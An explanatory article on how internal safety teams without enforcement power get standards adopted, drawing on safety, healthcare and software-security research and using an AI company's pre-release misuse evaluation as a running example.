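# How internal safety teams without enforcement power get their standards adopted

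## What an advisory safety team is and what counts as adoption

An advisory safety team is a group of specialists inside an organisation who may recommend practices, train people, and measure and report on what other teams do. It cannot order other teams to comply and has no enforcement power, which is the formal right to block, stop or penalise work that breaks a standard. It therefore has to get people to follow its standards in other ways. Construction companies, hospitals, software firms, the United Nations and companies that train large AI models have teams of this kind.

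Suppose an AI company has a six-person safety team and forty other teams, some of which train models while the rest build products on them. The safety team has written a standard under which the team responsible for a release should first run a fixed set of test prompts, with rules for scoring the answers, to see whether the model will help with certain dangerous requests. This evaluation takes two days. Nobody in the forty teams reports to the safety team, releases don't need its approval, and each of its members has six or seven teams to look after. If the head of a product team says there is no time before Thursday's launch, the safety team can explain why the evaluation matters, offer to help run it, and record that it wasn't done.

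### Line and staff

Management writers have long distinguished between line managers, who run the organisation's main work and make decisions about it, and staff specialists, who advise them. IRMI's *Safety Practitioners Interaction with Construction Crews*, a trade commentary, describes this arrangement on a building site. The superintendent manages the project and the foreman manages the crew, and both can assign tasks, promote people and fire them. The safety practitioner works on the same site but directs none of the production work. Rae and Provan, two safety researchers, suggest in their podcast episode *How do safety professionals influence?* that the idea came from the military, where some functions support the chain of command from outside it. Provan reckons that a safety professional's job is almost 99% influence, and that the rest is tasks such as drafting policies, specifying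 training and classifying incidents. His figure is offhand, but he has spent his career in staff roles.

Daudigeos's *In Their Profession's Service* (2013), a study of occupational safety and health managers in a multinational construction company, gives a more exact definition. Staff professionals, he writes, use their professional knowledge to solve organisational problems but "do not belong to the hierarchy of authority", so they cannot rely on rank. Rank here means authority over the people they advise. The AI company's safety team might include its most eminent researcher, but the forty team heads still wouldn't have to obey her.

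Operational managers remain responsible for safety. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from RMIT University in Australia, notes that the drafters of an international framework for the profession avoided the title "safety manager" because they feared it would suggest that operational managers could hand that responsibility to safety staff.

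Daudigeos also discusses what organisation theorists call the embedded agency paradox. Staff specialists have to change the habits of an organisation that has already shaped their own habits, including their sense of what is reasonable to ask for. For example, the six people in the safety team may have come from product teams and know the release calendar by heart. They may have settled on a two-day evaluation because the calendar allows two days, without asking how long a sound test would take. The managers in Daudigeos's study worked around such constraints by building up legitimacy and using unobtrusive influence. *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) examines influence in the other direction, from managers' expectations to what safety professionals do. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's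 account, regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, and the safety professionals' work came to centre on demonstrating it. A qualitative study of this kind can show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### From advice to a veto

Between bare advice and full enforcement power lie several other rights, and the Thursday launch shows how they differ.

If a safety team can only advise, the product head can hear its objection and ship anyway. An escalation right lets the team take the disagreement to a more senior decision-maker, such as the chief technology officer. The team still doesn't make the decision, but the product head can no longer settle the dispute alone. The right is hard to use often, because a chief technology officer won't hear forty disputes a month.

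Under a comply-or-explain rule, every team must run the evaluation or give written reasons for not doing so. A team that skips the evaluation can still launch, but the product head's name is on the explanation. How much that matters depends on who reads it. If nobody does, a team can skip the evaluation just by writing "no time".

A release gate is a point in development that work cannot pass without approval from a named person or team. Whether a gate gives the safety team power depends on whose approval it requires. If the approver is the product head's boss, the safety team is still giving advice, only at a fixed moment and to someone who has to listen before signing. A veto lets the safety team stop the release itself, at least until someone at the top overrules it. A team is still advisory if it can escalate or demand an explanation, but not if it holds a veto or its own signature opens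 the gate.

Real jobs don't fit neatly on this scale. Danish law requires construction projects to have safety coordinators. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, these coordinators depend on good relations with contractors but also feel a moral duty to stop work when they think it necessary. They describe themselves as both "the policeman" and "the pleaser". In *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed safety professionals at an energy company and found a similar contradiction between influence through relationships and formal authority. Advisers can also draw authority from outside the company. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required companies to engage expert support for their safety systems, which gave a legal basis to the advice of staff who could not command anyone.

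Managers may hand tasks to safety specialists for different reasons, and the reason affects the power that comes with the task. In a 1995 scheme summarised by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, the safety scientist Andrew Hale distinguished experts, who know more than the manager; coordinators, who mainly have more time; and controllers, who check things that managers would probably not check on their own initiative. Hale warned that controllers may fall into finger-pointing while managers become evasive, and that a coordinator can make it easy for the manager to treat safety as somebody else's job.

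Formal authority is not enough by itself. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two professional groups that oversaw compliance in university laboratories. These professionals had formal authority over the people they advised but struggled to exercise it. Each group's success in gaining voluntary compliance depended partly on which tasks it chose to keep doing itself. So even a safety team with a veto would have some of an advisory team's problems.

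### Three stages of adoption

People who say an organisation has adopted a standard may mean any of three things. Formal acceptance means that the forty team heads have agreed to the standard, or a vice-president has announced it. Changed practice means that teams run the evaluation before each release, on the version users will get, and look at the score before deciding whether to ship. Changed outcome means that fewer released models help with dangerous requests.

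A standard counts as adopted when people change their practice to follow it. Signing it is not enough, and changed outcomes are not the right test because they also depend on whether the standard was any good.

Suppose all forty team heads sign in January. By June, twenty-six teams have run the evaluation before their latest release, and eleven of those ran it on the final version rather than an earlier one. The safety team could report adoption of 100%, 65% or 27.5% from the same facts. None of these figures measures whether fewer dangerous answers reached users.

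Advice can also go unimplemented. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of 25 interviews, mostly with people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said that some of their recommendations had not been implemented. The share of recommendations that were not implemented could be much lower than 80%.

When a safety team is small, other teams have to keep following its standards when none of its members is present. Rae and Provan make this point about safety professionals in general, who cannot sit in on every decision and would badly slow the organisation if every decision waited for them. A product team that runs an evaluation only when someone from the safety team is at the meeting has not really adopted it.

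### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisation theorists call this sort of gap decoupling. The classic account, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), concerns the gap between policy and practice. Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them) from its day-to-day work. They argued that many formal structures exist because laws, professions and public opinion expect a proper organisation to have them, whereas the prevailing theories held that organisations build them to coordinate work. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work.

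General rules often fit particular jobs poorly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. Strict enforcement would cause constant conflict and document the inconsistencies, so the organisation keeps its formal structure but lets daily work depart from it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal programme to improve teaching but is not usually in the classroom to see what teachers do with it.

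The AI company could end up in the same place without bad faith. It might announce the evaluation after an embarrassing newspaper story, and the policy might reassure customers and journalists while product heads still answer for launch dates. Meyer and Rowan insisted that people's confidence in such arrangements is "in no way fraudulent", since the same people often work informally to get good results.

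Meyer and Rowan expected organisations of this type to keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony, because inspection implies that people might not be acting competently or in good faith, and it can expose the deviations that the formal structure conceals. If they are right, a safety team that can only advise and measure will find its measuring unwelcome, however tactful it is. The paper is theoretical, and it supports its propositions with examples but does not measure how often they hold. Meyer and Rowan also allowed that organisations tend to control work closely where outsiders can easily judge the output. Safety seems likely to be harder to judge, because its output is largely accidents that do not happen.

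Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this picture had become too narrow. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say. The more common and more consequential gap, they argued, is now between means and ends, where people carry out a policy faithfully but it does little for its purpose. When the link between activity and goal is obscure, they expected internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and organisations to divert resources from their core goals.

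In the AI company, this would mean that all forty teams run the evaluation on every final version but the rate of dangerous answers doesn't change. The test prompts might be single questions in English, for instance, while people get dangerous help from the model through long conversations or in other languages. A similar problem is well known in workplace safety, where researchers distinguish "safety work", the activities meant to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, professionals in the Australian energy sector believed that their bureaucratic processes were important but could also draw attention away from operational safety.

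Closing one gap can widen the other. The easiest standard to enforce across forty teams is a single uniform test with a pass mark, because anyone can check whether a team ran it. It is also the most likely to be wrong for some teams, because their models and users differ. If the safety team lets each product team adapt the test, the results may mean more, but it becomes harder to tell whether a team changed the test to suit its product or to avoid the standard. Researchers on corporate responsibility have met a version of this problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on them to move from asking whether companies carry out their social and environmental activities to asking what effect these have.

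### What shapes a safety professional's role

How far a team gets through these stages depends on many things besides its formal powers. In *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017) reviewed more than 100 publications from 30 years of research and sorted the influences on a safety professional's role into 25 factors: nine institutional, twelve relational and four individual.

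| Category | Theme | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | External | The law; accreditation of the profession; university education |
| Institutional | Organisational | The company's financial goals; its culture of safety; where safety staff sit in the structure; how their jobs are designed; how the company measures safety; how much paperwork safety involves |
| Relational | Challenge | Asking constructive questions; speaking up; blowing the whistle |
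| Relational | Authority | Decision rights; senior managers; the safety system |
| Relational | Alliance | Frontline workers; line managers; the processes of the business |
| Relational | Influence | Skill with people; relationships; the context of the organisation |
| Individual | Beliefs | Beliefs about safety |
| Individual | Capabilities | Understanding of risk; knowledge of safety in the field; the general skills of a knowledge worker |

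The Safety and Health Innovation Network gives the total as 28 in its text, but its table lists 25, the number in the original abstract.

Decision rights, which range from advice to veto, are one of the 25 factors. The list includes factors that researchers have linked to the role, in theory or from evidence, and does not rank them by their effect. Provan and colleagues themselves complained that there was little empirical research on what safety professionals do. The list is more useful for separating what a team can change from what it has to live with. Six people in an AI company cannot change the law or the company's financial objectives, but they can do something about their alliances with line managers, their knowledge of how the forty teams work, and the way the company measures safety.

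Advisory teams mostly use three instruments. In expert guidance, the safety team writes down how to run the evaluation, explains the reasons for it and helps teams that get stuck. Focal points are members of the forty operating teams who also act as their team's contact for the safety team; software firms and hospitals usually call them champions. In progress reporting, the safety team regularly rates each of the forty teams against the standard and shows the ratings to the teams, their leaders or the public.

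## Expert advice and written guidance

A specialist can advise a manager who is about to make a decision, or the safety team can write a standard for people to use when no specialist is present. Six people looking after forty teams can't discuss every decision, so most of their guidance has to be written. Someone still has to persuade managers to accept the standard, and researchers who study safety professionals have looked mostly at these conversations with managers.

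### Preparing to advise

For *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (2021), Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues interviewed thirty safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand. They used the critical incident technique, in which interviewers ask for detailed accounts of particular events, including failures. In *Tactics to influence*, a trade magazine article, Madigan counts 35 successful attempts to influence a manager and 32 that met resistance.

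In their accounts of success, the interviewees emphasized planning. They decided what they wanted, chose when to raise it, and considered the manager's workload, interests, values and preferred way of communicating. They learned how the business worked by visiting sites, joining committees with people from other departments, finding mentors outside safety and taking business courses. Many also believed that managers had to trust them first, and they tried to earn that trust by showing that they knew their subject, admitting what they didn't know and keeping promises.

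At the AI company, a specialist who prepared like this would find out when product heads draw up the release calendar and ask for the two days of testing then. The same request is much harder to grant in launch week, because the product head has already promised customers a date.

Safety professionals often get no chance to make requests early. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites a study from Québec in which managers regularly sought safety advice on technical details but rarely on strategic matters, such as which machinery to buy. In a French survey, 44% of safety professionals said they had no place in management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. Other research on construction found that risk controls work better the earlier safety is considered in decisions.

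### Eleven ways to make a request

Madigan, Way and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, surveyed 385 safety professionals about the tactics they used on decision-makers and how well they thought their attempts had gone. According to Rae and Provan, the survey drew on a scheme of eleven tactics by the management scholar Yukl. The right-hand column below gives an imagined example of each tactic in the week of the Thursday launch.

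| Tactic | What the adviser does | What the safety team might tell the product head |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons and evidence | "The last version helped with nine dangerous requests. Fixing that after launch would take three weeks." |
| Inspirational appeal | Links the request to the listener's values | "You wanted this to be the product that schools trust." |
| Consultation | Asks the listener for suggestions | "How would you fit two days of testing into this schedule?" |
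| Collaboration | Offers help | "We'll run it with your engineers tomorrow." |
| Coalition | Brings in other people who want the same thing | "The heads of legal and security are asking for this too." |
| Legitimating | Appeals to rules, policy, rank or an outside authority | "Company policy requires it." |
| Exchange | Offers something in return | "Run it and we'll write your launch documentation." |
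| Apprising | Points out a personal benefit | "It will look good in your performance review." |
| Pressure | Demands, threatens or nags | "We'll ask you every morning until you run it." |
| Ingratiation | Flatters | "Nobody here tests as carefully as your team." |
| Personal appeal | Draws on friendship or loyalty | "Please, do this one for me." |

The choice of tactics explained a significant amount of the variation in how effective the professionals thought they were. Rational persuasion and inspirational appeals were associated with higher perceived effectiveness, and legitimating and exchange with lower. Tactics and effectiveness also varied with the professionals' age, gender and experience, the size of the organisation, and how well developed its approach to safety was.

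Madigan and colleagues identified ten tactics in the thirty interviews. Seven are in the table, and the other three were new: coaching, storytelling and social proof (pointing to what others already do). Exchange, apprising, ingratiation and personal appeals didn't appear among the ten.

Because the interviewees described whole episodes, the researchers could also see the order in which the professionals tried different tactics. They usually began with rational persuasion. When a manager resisted, they most often came back with allies, and they also used legitimating mainly at this stage. Rational persuasion was common in both failed and successful attempts, and Madigan thinks its quality largely explains the difference. Successful attempts more often included a business case or an argument from evidence, while weaker ones relied on a brief explanation or an unsupported assertion.

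### What managers thought of it

All of this came from the advisers themselves, so Madigan, Way and colleagues surveyed 145 managers and compared their answers with those of the 385 professionals. They believed their paper, *Differences between managers' and safety professionals' perceptions of upwards influence attempts* (2022), was the first study to report these attempts from the managers' side.

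The managers thought rational persuasion worked best. Legitimating (appealing to rules) and personal appeals were negatively associated with effectiveness. The professionals agreed with much of this but believed that a wider range of tactics worked. Yet rational persuasion and legitimating were the two tactics advisers used most, so safety professionals seem to keep appealing to rules even though neither they nor their managers think it works well.

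One explanation is that advisers turn to rules when they are already losing. If they mostly use legitimating after a manager has rejected their first argument, they will use it mainly in the hardest disputes, and it will be associated with failure even if it helps a little. Madigan reports that it worked better in follow-up attempts than in first ones, which fits this explanation. The manager may also cause both the appeals to rules and the failures. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's summary of the 2022 study, people believed that managers with a command-and-control style prompted advisers to use harder tactics, including pressure and appeals to rules. Such managers might be difficult to persuade by any method. A correlation in a survey can't separate these possibilities, so the results don't show that an adviser who stopped mentioning the rules would do better.

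Estimates of how common legitimating is also depend on the research method. Two-thirds of the thirty interviewees described no appeal to rules in any of their episodes. Some said they preferred softer tactics, and others said their leaders cared more about tangible benefits than about complying with legislation. Surveys ask about habits, whereas interviewees choose from the episodes they remember, and they may prefer to remember those in which they reasoned well.

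Madigan and her colleagues later became more sympathetic to the tactic. For *When Is Legitimating Legitimate?* (2023), they interviewed thirty professionals and found that their use of it depended on their goals and the situation. An adviser might cite the law to get a regulated hazard under control, for example, but avoid doing so in a company whose culture made it unwelcome. They concluded that researchers may sometimes confuse legitimating with rational persuasion, especially where a company employs the adviser to help it comply with the law. The two do overlap. If a customer's contract requires misuse results before delivery, a specialist who tells the product head so is both citing a rule and giving a good reason to run the test.

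These studies measured perceptions, and nobody checked whether the managers who praised rational persuasion then changed what their teams did. Managers also have some incentive to say that evidence persuades them, because that is more flattering than admitting they gave in to pressure. Rae doubts that surveys can show which tactics people use, since people aren't very aware of how they influence others.

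People may also agree to a standard but not keep following it. Rae and Provan call acting without being convinced "reluctant compliance", and Provan thinks changes won this way are less likely to last. A product head who gives in to daily nagging might run the evaluation this week and drop it when the nagging stops.

### Influence at a construction company

Surveys treat influence as a series of single requests, while Daudigeos's *In Their Profession's Service* covers what safety staff do between them. He spent 18 months studying a French construction group, which Rae and Provan identify as Vinci. He began with open-ended interviews, company documents and several days watching work on building sites. He then held 40 interviews in eight subsidiaries with safety staff, site managers, top managers and workers. Finally, he chose 18 more interviews from across the group's 231 subsidiaries to vary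 the kind of work, location, unit size, and financial and safety performance.

Early on, he found that the influence of safety staff depended mainly on conditions outside their control. They could get little done in a subsidiary that was short of money. A good safety record also made it hard to start anything new, while a poor one gave them much more influence than usual. So safety staff have the least influence before anything has gone wrong, when prevention would be most useful.

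Within those limits, they built up their standing before they needed it. They kept in touch with safety staff at competitors and contractual partners, and with regulators and professional bodies, so that their proposals could have outside backing. Inside the company they built relationships with senior people and those in key functions, which gave them a way into purchasing and design decisions they would otherwise have missed. Rae and Provan add that it helped if others could see these relationships, because people listen more readily to someone a powerful manager listens to.

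They also fitted the argument to the listener, so they could present the same change as cheaper, quicker, legally safer or morally right. If the listener resisted, they switched to warning of legal trouble, much as in the Australian interviews. They told success stories too, and might get a practice working in one business unit and then praise it to the others.

Some of this was arguably deceptive. One safety professional wanted a site manager to replace a material with a more expensive one that he thought was safer. A government report had found no information suggesting that the existing material was harmful. He told the manager that there was a government report into its health effects and that they needed a healthier option, and the manager switched. Daudigeos thought that tactics like these would look deceptive if their goal were less admirable. Rae calls it lying. He also points out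 that safety staff shift their arguments in the same way to defend procedures that don't work. They first say that the procedure is effective, then that the law requires it, and finally that removing it would upset the whole system.

An adviser who will see the same managers for years has a practical reason to be honest with them. Rae recommends telling managers when the evidence for a request is weak, so that they take notice when it is strong. This seems especially good advice in an AI company, where many product heads can read an evaluation report themselves and would soon notice an exaggeration. Promises that safety improves economic performance need similar care, because Rae and Provan report that the data showed no pattern linking the two across the subsidiaries.

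The remaining tactics relied less on persuasion. Safety staff built their requirements into existing processes, such as work permits, site inspections, induction training and design reviews. They also managed the flow of information about incidents. And they used the group's purchasing power to make subcontractors meet its safety requirements. One clause in a standard contract can reach every subcontractor who signs it. The AI safety team might do something similar by adding a question about the evaluation to the form that teams already fill in to reserve computers for a launch.

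Daudigeos's study gives a good account of how staff specialists operate, but it covers only one company and doesn't measure how many practices changed, whether injuries fell, or how much each tactic contributes.

Advisers can also build their own position in ways that do little for the standard. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies based on qualitative research in 12 Italian hospitals, describes two ways staff such as quality managers kept their influence. Some shared their knowledge openly and connected different groups, while others kept it opaque and acted as consultants in a niche. A safety team that wants forty other teams to run a test without its help has to share its knowledge openly, because those teams can't follow a standard they don't understand.

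### Managers who know about a hazard and still don't act

According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's account, the work-environment researchers Hasle and Sørensen argue that managers may understand what causes a harm and how to prevent it, yet still resist the solution because it would disrupt the business or reduce its output. They say safety staff have usually relied on either regulation or knowledge. The knowledge strategy, like rational persuasion, assumes that managers will act once they understand the problem and its solution.

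In *When health and safety interventions meet real life challenges* (2011), the same two researchers also wrote that enforcement has only a limited effect on the core problems workers experience. Employers and employees don't always follow expert advice, and when they do, the measures often fail to solve complicated problems.

Their alternative is for safety professionals to become "political navigators" who learn the company's strategy, get into decision-making meetings, and shape proposals to appeal to the people whose support they need. AI ethics staff who present ethics as a matter of product quality do something similar.

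The objection is strong. The product head may agree that the evaluation would catch dangerous answers and still launch on Thursday, because she is responsible for the date and somebody else will deal with the consequences. A better slide deck on misuse won't change her decision, but she might run the test if it took one night instead of two days, or if a customer asked for the results. Navigation has limits too. Sometimes the safe choice would set a manager back considerably and offer her nothing, so the adviser has no interest of hers to appeal to.

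### What written guidance achieves by itself

Once managers have agreed to a standard, the safety team can circulate it. The best evidence on the effect of doing so comes from healthcare, where researchers have run many trials of sending clinicians guidelines, articles and other printed material. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has reviewed these trials several times. Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, in *Printed educational materials*, concluded that such materials, used alone, may slightly improve both clinicians' practice and patients' health compared with doing nothing. The review covered 84 studies, according to an NHS summary of the same title.

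An earlier version of the review shows roughly how small "slightly" is. It found a benefit to professional practice of between 0.02 and 0.13 standardised mean differences, according to Grudniewicz and colleagues (2015) in *Implementation Science*. This measure divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual results, so researchers can compare studies that used different scales. If clinicians' performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.02 would lift an average clinician from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and an effect of 0.13 would lift her to about the 55th.

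The quality of the underlying studies varied. Half of the randomised trials were at risk of selection bias, meaning the groups might have differed from the start. Most of the studies that followed a trend over time were retrospective, and either didn't specify the expected effect in advance or didn't account for changes already under way. Giguère and colleagues couldn't tell which features of the materials made them more effective, or how the materials compared with other methods. The review therefore gives a safety team little help in choosing between a two-page guide and a twenty-page one, but good reason not to expect much from either alone.

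Software security seems to have the same problem. *DASP* (Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers already have security standards from several respected organisations and hundreds of free online resources. They still introduce vulnerabilities, and the US standards institute NIST identified more than 18,000 in 2021. There might have been more without the guidance, but making it available hasn't been enough.

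### Visits and menial work

Guidance can also be delivered in person, which takes more effort. In healthcare, this is called educational outreach. A trained visitor meets clinicians at their workplace to discuss how they practise. This costs much more per person than a document, but the visitor can answer objections and see what keeps clinicians from following the guidance.

What visitors do when they arrive also matters, and Huising's comparison of two groups of laboratory compliance staff is unusually good evidence of this. Over two years at a large American research university, she followed biosafety officers, who oversaw biological materials, and health physicists, who oversaw radioactive ones. Both groups had formal authority, similar resources and much the same duties, and she compared their work in 71 laboratories that both oversaw. Researchers in those laboratories complained repeatedly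 to managers about the biosafety officers but never about the health physicists.

Huising traces the difference to scut work, medical staff's term for menial work that needs no special expertise. The health physicists kept the job of handling contaminated material. It regularly took them into the laboratories, where they learned how each one worked and got to know the people. They could then tell when to accommodate a researcher and when to insist. The biosafety officers, who outsourced these chores and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions, eventually lost responsibility for their area.

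This finding runs against a common belief among professionals that dirty or routine tasks damage their standing as experts. The comparison covers only two groups at one university, and they oversaw different materials. Researchers also grumbled about both groups among themselves. But both groups worked with the same laboratories, which rules out the explanation that one had more difficult people to deal with.

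The university itself planned the opposite approach. In 1999 inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency found no major violations there, but they were alarmed that staff couldn't say what procedures kept the laboratories compliant. The university agreed to build a management system in which specialists would put their knowledge into manuals and checklists and advise from a distance, while departments took over daily compliance. The inspectors' concern was reasonable, since good practice that only a few people know is hard to repeat or extend. But manuals written at a distance can miss what the health physicists learned by visiting the laboratories.

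At the AI company, the equivalent of scut work might be cleaning up test data, fixing the script that runs the evaluation, or scoring answers. A safety team that does some of this for a few product teams will learn why people skip the test. It can't do this for all forty teams, so it should put what it learns into the standard.

### What makes a standard usable

Larios-Vargas and colleagues offer a framework for diagnosing why people don't follow guidance. They interviewed 28 software practitioners, 19 engineers and nine security specialists, and identified 33 drivers of adoption in seven categories. The framework builds on a general model of behaviour, in which people do something only if they have the capability and opportunity to do it and want to do it more than whatever competes with it at that moment.

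For the misuse evaluation, capability means that engineers know how to run the test and score the answers. Opportunity includes time, computers and a working tool, as well as colleagues who treat testing as normal. Motivation includes habit and feeling as well as deliberate intention. The researchers add two beliefs from psychology: that one can do the task, and that doing it will reduce the threat. More training wouldn't help an engineer who can run the evaluation but thinks it catches nothing.

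A written document mainly adds knowledge, which is one part of capability. This may be why documents achieve so little alone. The model lists nine kinds of intervention. A team without enforcement power can't use coercion, can rarely use restriction (closing off the alternatives by rule), and may have few rewards to offer. That leaves education, persuasion, training, setting an example, removing obstacles and changing people's work surroundings.

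The DASP study is better at identifying possible causes of adoption than at measuring their importance. The engineers came from the researchers' own industry contacts, and interviews can't show how much adoption would rise if a company acted on any of the 33 drivers. Still, together with the research on workplace safety, the study supports some advice about drafting.

A standard needs a clear threshold. If it requires only "acceptable risk," each team decides what is acceptable, and a team close to a launch will tend to be lenient. With a number, the team knows before it starts what result it needs, and an outsider can check whether the team achieved it. If the number is wrong, people can argue about it openly and change it.

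The safety team should also consult the people who will use the standard before finishing the draft. Danish safety coordinators told researchers that they worked best when they proposed solutions that let production continue, and it is hard to know what production needs without asking. Even then, a general rule will fit some jobs badly. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, Provan and others argued in 2020 that people may start hiding what they do if a central team treats every variation as a violation. The standard should therefore name someone who can approve variations and record the reasons.

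Next, a team needs a ready-made tool. Larios-Vargas and colleagues give the example of security tools that fit into developers' normal workflow and alert them to possible risks. If forty teams each have to write their own script for the misuse test, the company gets forty slightly different tests. A single script from the safety team saves work and makes the results comparable.

A safe default goes further, because it changes what happens when nobody does anything. If the release software starts an evaluation automatically, the evaluation runs even when a busy team would have forgotten the safety team's request for it. Teams can still cancel, so the default isn't a release gate, but skipping the evaluation now takes effort. The safety team also has to persuade only whoever runs the release software, rather than forty product heads and then their successors.

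People can run a test for years without reading the results, and this is easier when the test runs automatically by default. The results should therefore appear somewhere the team will look anyway, such as the page where it approves launches.

### Rewriting a vague rule

Many organisations would write the AI company's rule as "evaluate for misuse before release". Nobody would object to that wording, but it is too vague to tell for certain whether a team has followed it. The table shows what it leaves open and one way to fill the gaps, using illustrative numbers.

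| Part | What the vague rule leaves open | The rewritten standard |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who has to do it | The head of the team that releases the model |
| Trigger | What counts as a release | Any new or retrained model, or any change to its safety filters, that will reach people outside the company |
| Test | What counts as evaluating | The company's 400 misuse prompts, run on the exact version that users will get and scored by the published rules |
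| Threshold | What result is good enough | Dangerous help in no more than 4 of the 400 answers |
| Deadline | How long before release | Score filed by noon, two working days before launch |

The threshold and the size of the test should be set together. A limit of four dangerous answers in 400 prompts and a limit of one in 100 both allow a rate of 1%, but the shorter test is much easier to pass by luck. If a model gives dangerous help 2% of the time, twice the permitted rate, and each prompt is an independent draw, it would pass the 100-prompt test about 40% of the time and the 400-prompt test about 10% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the longer test about 95% of the time, so the extra prompts don't make the test much harder for a good model to pass.

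For a Thursday launch, the score is due at noon on Tuesday. If the test takes two full working days, it has to run on Friday and Monday, so the product team needs a final version of its model by Friday morning. The safety team thinks it is asking for two days of work, but the product head hears that her engineers can't touch the model for almost a week. If a better script cut the test to one night, the engineers could keep working until Monday evening. That change would probably do more for adoption than another presentation about misuse.

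Consultation is likely to reveal other problems. A team that adjusts its safety filters every day would trigger the full test every day, so it might agree with the safety team on a short nightly test and a full weekly one. A team whose users have long conversations with the model might need some of those conversations in its test set. Both changes should go into the standard, with a date for reviewing them. Otherwise they become private arrangements that the next head of the team won't know about.

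The safety team can then ask the owner of the release software to set it to start the test whenever a team marks a version as final. The software would show the score on the launch page and prompt anyone who cancels the test for a name and a reason. If the Thursday model gives nine dangerous answers, the product head can still launch it, but she will have seen that number first, and the safety team will have had since Tuesday to help her lower it.

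## Networks of focal points and champions

Teams still run into problems when they have a clear standard and a ready-made script. An engineer may not know whether a small change counts as a release, or the script may fail the night before the score is due. A focal point, or champion, within the team can deal with such problems immediately. The United Nations has a similar network of gender focal points.

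The main attraction of a focal point is being there when the specialists aren't. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, reports that a champion gives the security team a direct contact among the developers and lets the developers concentrate on building features. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a systematic review of how companies build security into rapid software development, adds that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider holding them up. The review cites only one paper for this, but this claim fits Huising's finding that laboratory researchers complained less about the compliance staff they knew.

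A focal point has no more power to enforce standards than the safety team does. Hocke and Cano point out in their conference slides, *Security Champions*, that champions don't report to the security team and have no formal authority over their teammates or their team's priorities. A network puts forty people inside the teams, where it is easier to persuade colleagues to adopt a standard, but they can't require it.

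### How a network works

*Security champions* (2025), part of the UK Health Security Agency's standards for its software developers, requires each delivery team to nominate at least one champion and give that person time and training. Champions needn't be experts, but they should have a strong interest in secure development. They should take part in design reviews and incident response, and meet the security staff regularly.

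At the AI company, training would cover how to run the misuse test and when to ask a specialist about a doubtful answer. Protected time means that the focal point's manager has agreed to reduce her product work by the four hours she spends on safety.

A focal point also needs a way to reach the central team and other focal points. Bouvet, a Norwegian IT consultancy, gives its champions a shared chat channel and a monthly online gathering with security news, a talk and a quiz. The Developer Guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends a support network because the role can be lonely.

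Suppose one of the forty teams builds a homework tutor. The standard requires the full test after any change to the model or its safety filters. The tutor's focal point knows which files contain the filters, so she adds a note to the team's release checklist saying that anyone who edits those files must finish by the Friday morning before a Thursday launch. Her teammates can then follow the standard without reading it. A specialist responsible for six or seven teams would struggle to do this local translation for each of them.

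She then notices that her teammates rewrite the tutor's standing instructions almost every day. These instructions can change how the model answers a dangerous request, but the standard doesn't cover them. She reports the gap, and the safety team learns from other focal points that nine more teams do the same thing. It can now fix the standard for all ten. Without the network, each team might have settled the question privately, in whatever way suited its release date.

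A network of this kind suits companies whose teams plan their own work. *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) describes how the software company Visma decided against a compliance-driven security programme because the programme had to work in self-managed teams. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Visma, so it is better evidence of the company's reasoning than of its results.

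### People whom colleagues already consult

A team's focal point can be someone whose advice colleagues already seek, or someone a manager appoints. Health researchers call the first an opinion leader. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) explain in the Cochrane review *Local opinion leaders* that opinion leaders earn their influence through technical competence, approachability and conformity to the group's norms, rather than through a formal position. They reserve the word "champion" for people appointed by management, and say it is unclear whether champions have influence because their colleagues respect them or because their managers back them.

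Most of the reviewed studies identified opinion leaders by the sociometric method, a questionnaire that asks everyone in a group which colleagues are knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching others. Researchers can also observe the group, ask a few well-informed members who the leaders are, or ask people about their own influence. Different methods identify different people, and nobody knows which method finds the most effective opinion leaders.

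An AI company's safety team could identify champions with little effort by asking every engineer, "Who would you go to if the model gave a strange answer the day before launch?" If the product head chose the champions instead, they might name whoever had the lightest workload.

Flodgren and colleagues included 24 randomised studies and used 18 of them for their main estimate of how much opinion leaders improved health professionals' compliance with recommended practice. For each outcome, they subtracted the gap in compliance between the two groups before the programme from the gap after it. If compliance rose from 50% to 65% in hospitals with an opinion leader and from 52% to 57% in the others, the gap would be −2 percentage points before and 8 after, so the adjusted gain would be 10 points.

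| What the studies compared | Median gain in percentage points | Spread of results (middle half, unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Any programme with opinion leaders, against any alternative without them | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leaders alone, against nothing | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leaders alone, against one other measure | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Opinion leaders added to other measures, against the same measures without them | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
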